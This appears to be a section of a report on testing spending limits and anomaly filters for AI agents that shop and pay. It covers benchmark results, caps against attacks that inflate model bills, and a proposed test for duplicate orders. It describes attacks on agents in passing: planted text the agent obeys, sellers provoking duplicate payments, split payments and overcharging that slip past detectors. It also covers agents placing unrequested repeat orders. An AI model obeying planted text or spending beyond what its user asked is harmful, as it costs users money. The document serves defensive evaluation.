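Suppose an agent ordered the same $40 headphones five times. When a tester replays the log with a quota of one order, the quota blocks the last four, and the tester credits it with saving $160. After the first block, a live agent might instead check its order history, ask the user, give up, or buy the headphones from another shop. If it bought them elsewhere, the first shop's quota would save much less than $160. A replay can also overstate the harm of a block if a live agent would have found another legitimate way to finish.

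Small changes in conditions can greatly alter an agent's behaviour. *RealGUINoise* compares runs of the same task on a clean page and on one with faults such as pop-ups or slow loading. Even when the agent completed both runs, its steps differed by roughly 81 edits per 100 steps (0.81 on a measure modelled on the word error rate in speech recognition). Some of this difference is probably ordinary variation between runs, but the result is another reason to test a gate with a live agent.

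### Agentic Commerce Bench

Srivastava and Paul's benchmark is the most detailed test of filters on agents' payments, though its payments are far smaller than a typical online purchase. The payments use x402, a protocol in which a server quotes a price and the agent pays before it receives anything. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes x402 as the most widely deployed protocol for agents that buy data and computing on their own. The agent pays in stablecoins, cryptocurrencies that track the value of an ordinary currency, and nobody can reverse a payment once it settles.

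Srivastava and Paul generated artificial sessions using prices from 1,647 services in a live catalogue and payment behaviour from 1,068 real payments. The real payments came from only six agents, and one agent made 81.6% of them. The test set contains 1,821 clean sessions, 533 with an accidental loss and 646 with an attack.

The attacks fall into twenty classes. Six break a fixed rule, for example by exceeding a limit or paying the wrong recipient. Four spread the harm over several payments that each look acceptable, and six involve a genuine seller that takes more than it should. The other four concern the agent itself, for example when it obeys planted text.

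No fixed amount separates normal payments from attacks. Each agent has its own limit, between 2.5 and 12 times its typical spending, so a $0.05 payment can be excessive for one agent and ordinary for another. About 15% of legitimate purchases also cost more than 1.15 times the quoted price, with a maximum of 2.1 times.

In the simulation, about 20% of payments fail, agents retry 70% of those, and 65% of the retries use a new key and pay twice. About 9% of payments therefore lead to an accidental duplicate.

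The thresholds were set using only a separate set of clean sessions, so the attacks could not influence them. Together, the detectors can flag up to 10% of clean sessions for review and block up to 1%. When each of the seven detectors was allowed to flag 10% on its own, they flagged 47% of clean sessions in total, slightly less than the 52.2% expected if the detectors were independent.

The table shows the classes closest to the problems in this report:

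| Type of session | Number tested | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 1,821 | 6.5% |
| Accidental loss | 533 | 99% |
| Replayed request | 23 | 96% |
| Payment over the agent's limit | 29 | 90% |
| Split payments | 30 | 53% |
| Excessive speed | 37 | 11% |
| Overcharging | 36 | 3% |
| Rotating payees | 27 | 0% |

The detectors did no better than chance on eight of the twenty classes, including overcharging and rotating payees. In two repeats with new agents and traffic, they flagged similar shares of clean sessions, 7.6% and 7.2%. The block rate exceeded the 1% limit in both repeats because many clean sessions tied for the highest risk score, so no threshold could block only some of them.

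### What the speed result means

Srivastava and Paul had about 30 sessions per class, so they put the margin of error at 19 percentage points either way. Even with that margin, the result for split payments is well above the clean rate, but the result for excessive speed is not.

The detectors flagged 4 of the 37 high-speed sessions. If they flagged these at the same 6.5% rate as clean sessions, they would flag 2.4 on average, and at least four about 22% of the time. The true rate for high-speed sessions could be from about 4% to 25%, so this test can't show whether the detectors respond to excessive speed. Reducing the margin of error to 10 percentage points would take at least 97 sessions per class.

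The result is also weak evidence of how well a purchase limit would stop a runaway agent. Srivastava and Paul reject any class that a detector could identify from a simple feature, such as session length or the number of actions, so that a detector can't score well just by counting. But counting would catch an agent that presses "Place order" 76 times in an hour, and the benchmark excludes such cases by design.

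### Duplicates by accident and on purpose

The duplicate detector caught all 28 sessions in which a seller provoked retries to get paid more than once. It also flagged 410 of 411 sessions in which an agent paid twice with no attacker involved. It can't tell the two apart because it only looks for two payments for one intent, and the payment data doesn't include the reason for the second payment.

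When the gate checks a second payment, it hardly matters whether a dishonest seller or a faulty harness caused it. The user needs to know the cause afterwards, though, to decide whether to avoid the seller or fix the harness.

The detector's high score depends on a fingerprint that identifies the intent behind each simulated request, a label many shops don't provide. The scores also apply to whole sessions, so they don't measure how much money an agent spent before the detector flagged it.

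### Does this carry over to $40 purchases?

The median payment in the data was $0.007. Srivastava and Paul assume that a human review costs $1, 143 times as much. They estimate that running the detectors on the test sessions would cost $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments. The $123 is close to $1 for each of the roughly 118 clean sessions flagged, so it seems to leave out reviews of the harmful ones. Adding reviews of the more than 500 flagged sessions with accidental losses would make the total cost several times larger.

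The system's calculated break-even point is a median payment of about $0.05. At a median of $5, its total cost falls to 22% of the money it protects, and most of that cost comes from harms it misses. A $40 purchase is far above the break-even point, so reviewing each payment looks affordable.

But this calculation uses a test set in which 39% of sessions contain an attack or an accidental loss. If only one session in 1,000 contained a duplicate, as in the earlier base-rate example, reviews at $1 each would cost about $6,590 per 100,000 sessions and save $3,960. The filter would then lose money even for headphones. It would save money if more than about one session in 600 contained a duplicate.

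The cost of a review matters just as much. If the user could answer a notification in a few seconds, at a cost of perhaps 10 cents, the same filter would save about six times its cost, assuming the user always answers correctly.

Card payments are also easier to recover than stablecoin payments, but Srivastava and Paul expect reversible payments to create the risk that customers will falsely claim their agent acted without permission. They had no data on agents that pay by card, so the benchmark can't show which effect is larger.

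Both authors work for Gordon AI, the company behind the detectors, which also runs a payment service for agents, according to its model card, *acb-guard-session-graph-rf*. The company has a commercial interest in showing that agents need better payment checks, and the paper reports that garak, an existing security scanner, caught none of the four classes that an agent's reasoning could reveal. Garak looks for attempts to break a model's safety rules, so this is more a mismatch of purpose than a defect. However, the authors also report many failures of their own detectors, and they have published the code.

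Results on an earlier version of the benchmark, with 15 attack scenarios, were much better. Gordon reports an F1 score of 0.93 for its full system and 0.12 for a rate limit alone. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are correct. The detectors and scenarios both changed between versions, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the gap between versions is a good reason to distrust a single score.

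### A cap that stopped every attack and every long task

In *Persistent Billable State*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested limits on tool calls against attacks that inflate the bill for using the model. A harness often sends the model the whole history at every step, and the provider charges for it each time, so one very long tool result can make every later step more expensive. The most expensive attack session cost $3.40, while no ordinary session in the comparison cost more than $0.025. The agents bought nothing, but the limits work much like those for purchases.

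The defence has three settings. Each also limits the size and growth of the text sent to the model.

| Setting | Consecutive tool turns | Total tool calls | Spending on the model | Replayed attacks stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 3 | 10 | $0.05 | 41 of 41 |
| Moderate | 5 | 15 | $0.10 | 41 of 41 |
| Relaxed | 10 | 30 | $0.50 | 41 of 41 |

The perfect scores provide almost no evidence about the caps on tool calls, because the check on text growth usually acted first. In one version of the moderate setting, it acted first in 40 of the 41 attacks. Removing the call caps did not change the cost of six sample attacks. To trigger the call caps, Zhang and colleagues had to write special test sequences in which the text grew slowly.

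Removing the growth check raised the cost of one sample attack almost sevenfold, from $0.022 to $0.151. The other checks still stopped the attack, so it would count as contained with or without the growth check, despite the higher cost.

At the moderate setting, the cap on consecutive turns stopped all 60 legitimate tasks of 8 to 12 steps, each at the sixth turn. The strict cap is lower, so it would presumably have stopped them too. The relaxed cap might have let some of them finish, but Zhang and colleagues report this test only for the moderate setting.

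A test on short tasks could easily miss that a limit is badly suited to longer work. The growth check wrongly triggered in only 2 of 1,050 runs of ordinary tasks, but the runs averaged about three turns, so a cap of five consecutive turns would rarely affect them.

Zhang and colleagues then changed the cap so that it applied only when the text was also growing. The revised cap interrupted none of the 60 long tasks, and the full defence still stopped all 41 replayed attacks. However, the $0.10 spending cap then stopped seven of those tasks.

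One test used a budget that grew with progress. The agent started with a $0.10 limit, which rose to $0.13 and then $0.16 as the harness confirmed that the agent had completed parts of the task. The model's own claims of progress did not raise the limit. In live runs with one small Mistral model, the agent completed 22 of 24 tasks with this budget and 13 with a fixed $0.10 cap. The average cost per session rose from $0.099 to $0.113, but the cost per completed task fell from about $0.18 to $0.12.

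The size of this benefit is uncertain because the order of the runs affected the results. With the fixed cap, the agent completed 4 of 12 tasks when that run came first and 9 of 12 when it came second. The provider charges less for text it has recently processed, which may have helped the later runs stay within budget.

A purchase quota could also depend on progress. If the user wants twelve gifts, the harness could allow each new order only after the shop has confirmed the previous one.

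Zhang and colleagues also tested the defence on live attacks. It stopped 23 of 25 sessions, and the model provider's own size limit ended the other two. In a separate live test, it stopped all 10 attacks and let all 20 ordinary tasks finish, but those tasks had only four steps each.

### Harms that need a different check

A purchase limit will miss some harms no matter how well an operator tunes it. The table groups these harms by cause and, for each cause, lists a check that uses information the limit lacks.

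| Harm | Why a rate limit misses it | A check that could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| One wrong purchase | There is only one order to count | The user's approval |
| Slow repetition | Each period stays within the limit | A total over a longer period |
| Splitting | Each payment is small | A total for the whole task |
| Many agents | Each agent has its own counter | A shared counter |
| An overcharging seller | The number of orders is normal | A comparison with the agreed price |

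The user usually has the best information about whether a single purchase is wrong. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* describes a wallet that lets the user approve each spending request and gives the agent a single-use card. If the user approves a mistake, the remaining protection is a refund. Fortune (2026) describes an American Express scheme that protects customers against errors by agents.

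An hourly limit can miss slow, repeated spending. An agent that buys the same $40 headphones once a day never breaks a limit of two orders an hour, but it spends $1,200 in 30 days. A $200 monthly cap would stop it after five pairs. According to Fortune (2026), Robinhood's credit card for agents has an optional monthly cap and can notify the user of payments above a chosen amount. If that amount were $100, the user would get no notification about the headphones because each payment is only $40.

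A limit on each payment also works poorly when an agent splits one purchase into several payments. The detectors in Agentic Commerce Bench caught about half of these cases by looking for a pattern. If the harness has the user's total budget for the errand, it can add up the payments without having to recognise a pattern.

A shared counter can apply one spending cap to several agents. *Token Budgets* (2026), a study of runaway model bills, tested one with four helper agents running at the same time under a joint cap of $0.05. The helpers spent $0.04 in total. The counter handled their requests in order of arrival, and one helper made 11 of the 23 calls.

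Filters have trouble catching overcharging because honest prices vary too. The benchmark's detectors tolerated prices up to 1.45 times the quote. At that tolerance, a seller could charge $58 for headphones quoted at $40 without triggering a flag. Srivastava and Paul estimate that catching more overcharging would mean refusing about a fifth of legitimate traffic.

Comparing the charge with an agreed price avoids this problem. In checkout systems such as UCP, the quote belongs to a particular checkout, so the harness can compare it with the final total before paying. The price other buyers see is also a useful reference, because a seller can't raise it for one agent alone. Neither comparison helps if the seller charges the right price but delivers something cheaper. The benchmark includes this case as a control that no payment check should detect, and the detectors flagged 4% of those sessions,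 slightly less than the percentage of clean sessions they flagged.

### A fair test of repeated purchase clicks

None of these tests has a screen agent press a realistic "Place order" button while the page hangs, and most shopping benchmarks wouldn't detect the duplicate order that could result. Zhang, Prasad and colleagues observe in *A Functionality-Grounded Benchmark for Evaluating Web Agents in E-commerce Domains* that such benchmarks mainly test product search and usually score task completion but not risks.

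A better test could use a simulated shop with a hidden record of every order and charge, like LIMBO's ledger. A program between the browser and the shop could create the faults. *WAREX* (Kara, Faisal and Nath, 2025) describes such a program, which delays pages by ten seconds or replaces them with errors without changing the agent or the website. The tester can choose which page it affects and on which visit.

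For a lost order, the program would show an error page and never pass the order on. For a lost acknowledgement, it would pass the order on and replace the shop's reply with the same error page. The agent would have to find out which had happened. Kara and colleagues expect a good agent to refresh the page and retry after an error, but on a checkout page that could place a second order, so a purchase test needs different scoring:

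| User's request | Fault | Correct result |
|---|---|---|
| One pair of headphones | None | One order |
| One pair | Confirmation takes 60 seconds | One order |
| One pair | Lost acknowledgement | One order |
| One pair | Lost order | One order, after a retry |
| One pair | Order arrives ten minutes late | One order, even if the agent has to stop and report an unclear outcome |
| Two identical pairs | None | Two pairs |
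| Twelve gifts | None | The twelve right gifts |
| Twelve gifts | One lost acknowledgement | The twelve right gifts |

The last case is probably the most useful, because the gate has to allow a legitimate bulk order and still catch one duplicate within it. The grader should compare each gift with the ledger. If it only checked that there were twelve orders, an agent that bought one gift twice and missed another would pass.

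The same agent should attempt every task under each of four conditions: no gate, a purchase quota, an anomaly filter, and a limit taken from the user's request plus a read-back. Before the test, the operator should tune the quota and the filter on separate legitimate tasks until both block the same share of those tasks. The runs should be live, in random order, and on a simulated clock so that an hourly limit has time to reset.

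A purchase test should report the share of all runs that end with the right orders. *RealGUINoise* gives an agent three attempts at a task and counts it as a success if at least one works, so an agent that bought the right number of headphones once and too many twice would pass. A purchase test also needs more than the ten steps that *RealGUINoise* allows, since an agent may use most of those just to reach the checkout.

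The number of runs a test needs depends on the question. If 300 runs in one condition produce no duplicates, the true rate is probably below 1%. A tester would need about 430 runs with each gate to distinguish one that lets duplicates through in 10% of runs from one that does so in 5%.

Testers should report the results for each condition separately, including the number of extra and missing orders, the money spent before any stop, and the time the user waited. An average over all conditions would depend mostly on how many tests of each one the tester included. To predict losses in real use, an operator would have to weight the conditions by how often they occur, using information available only from the records of shops and payment services.
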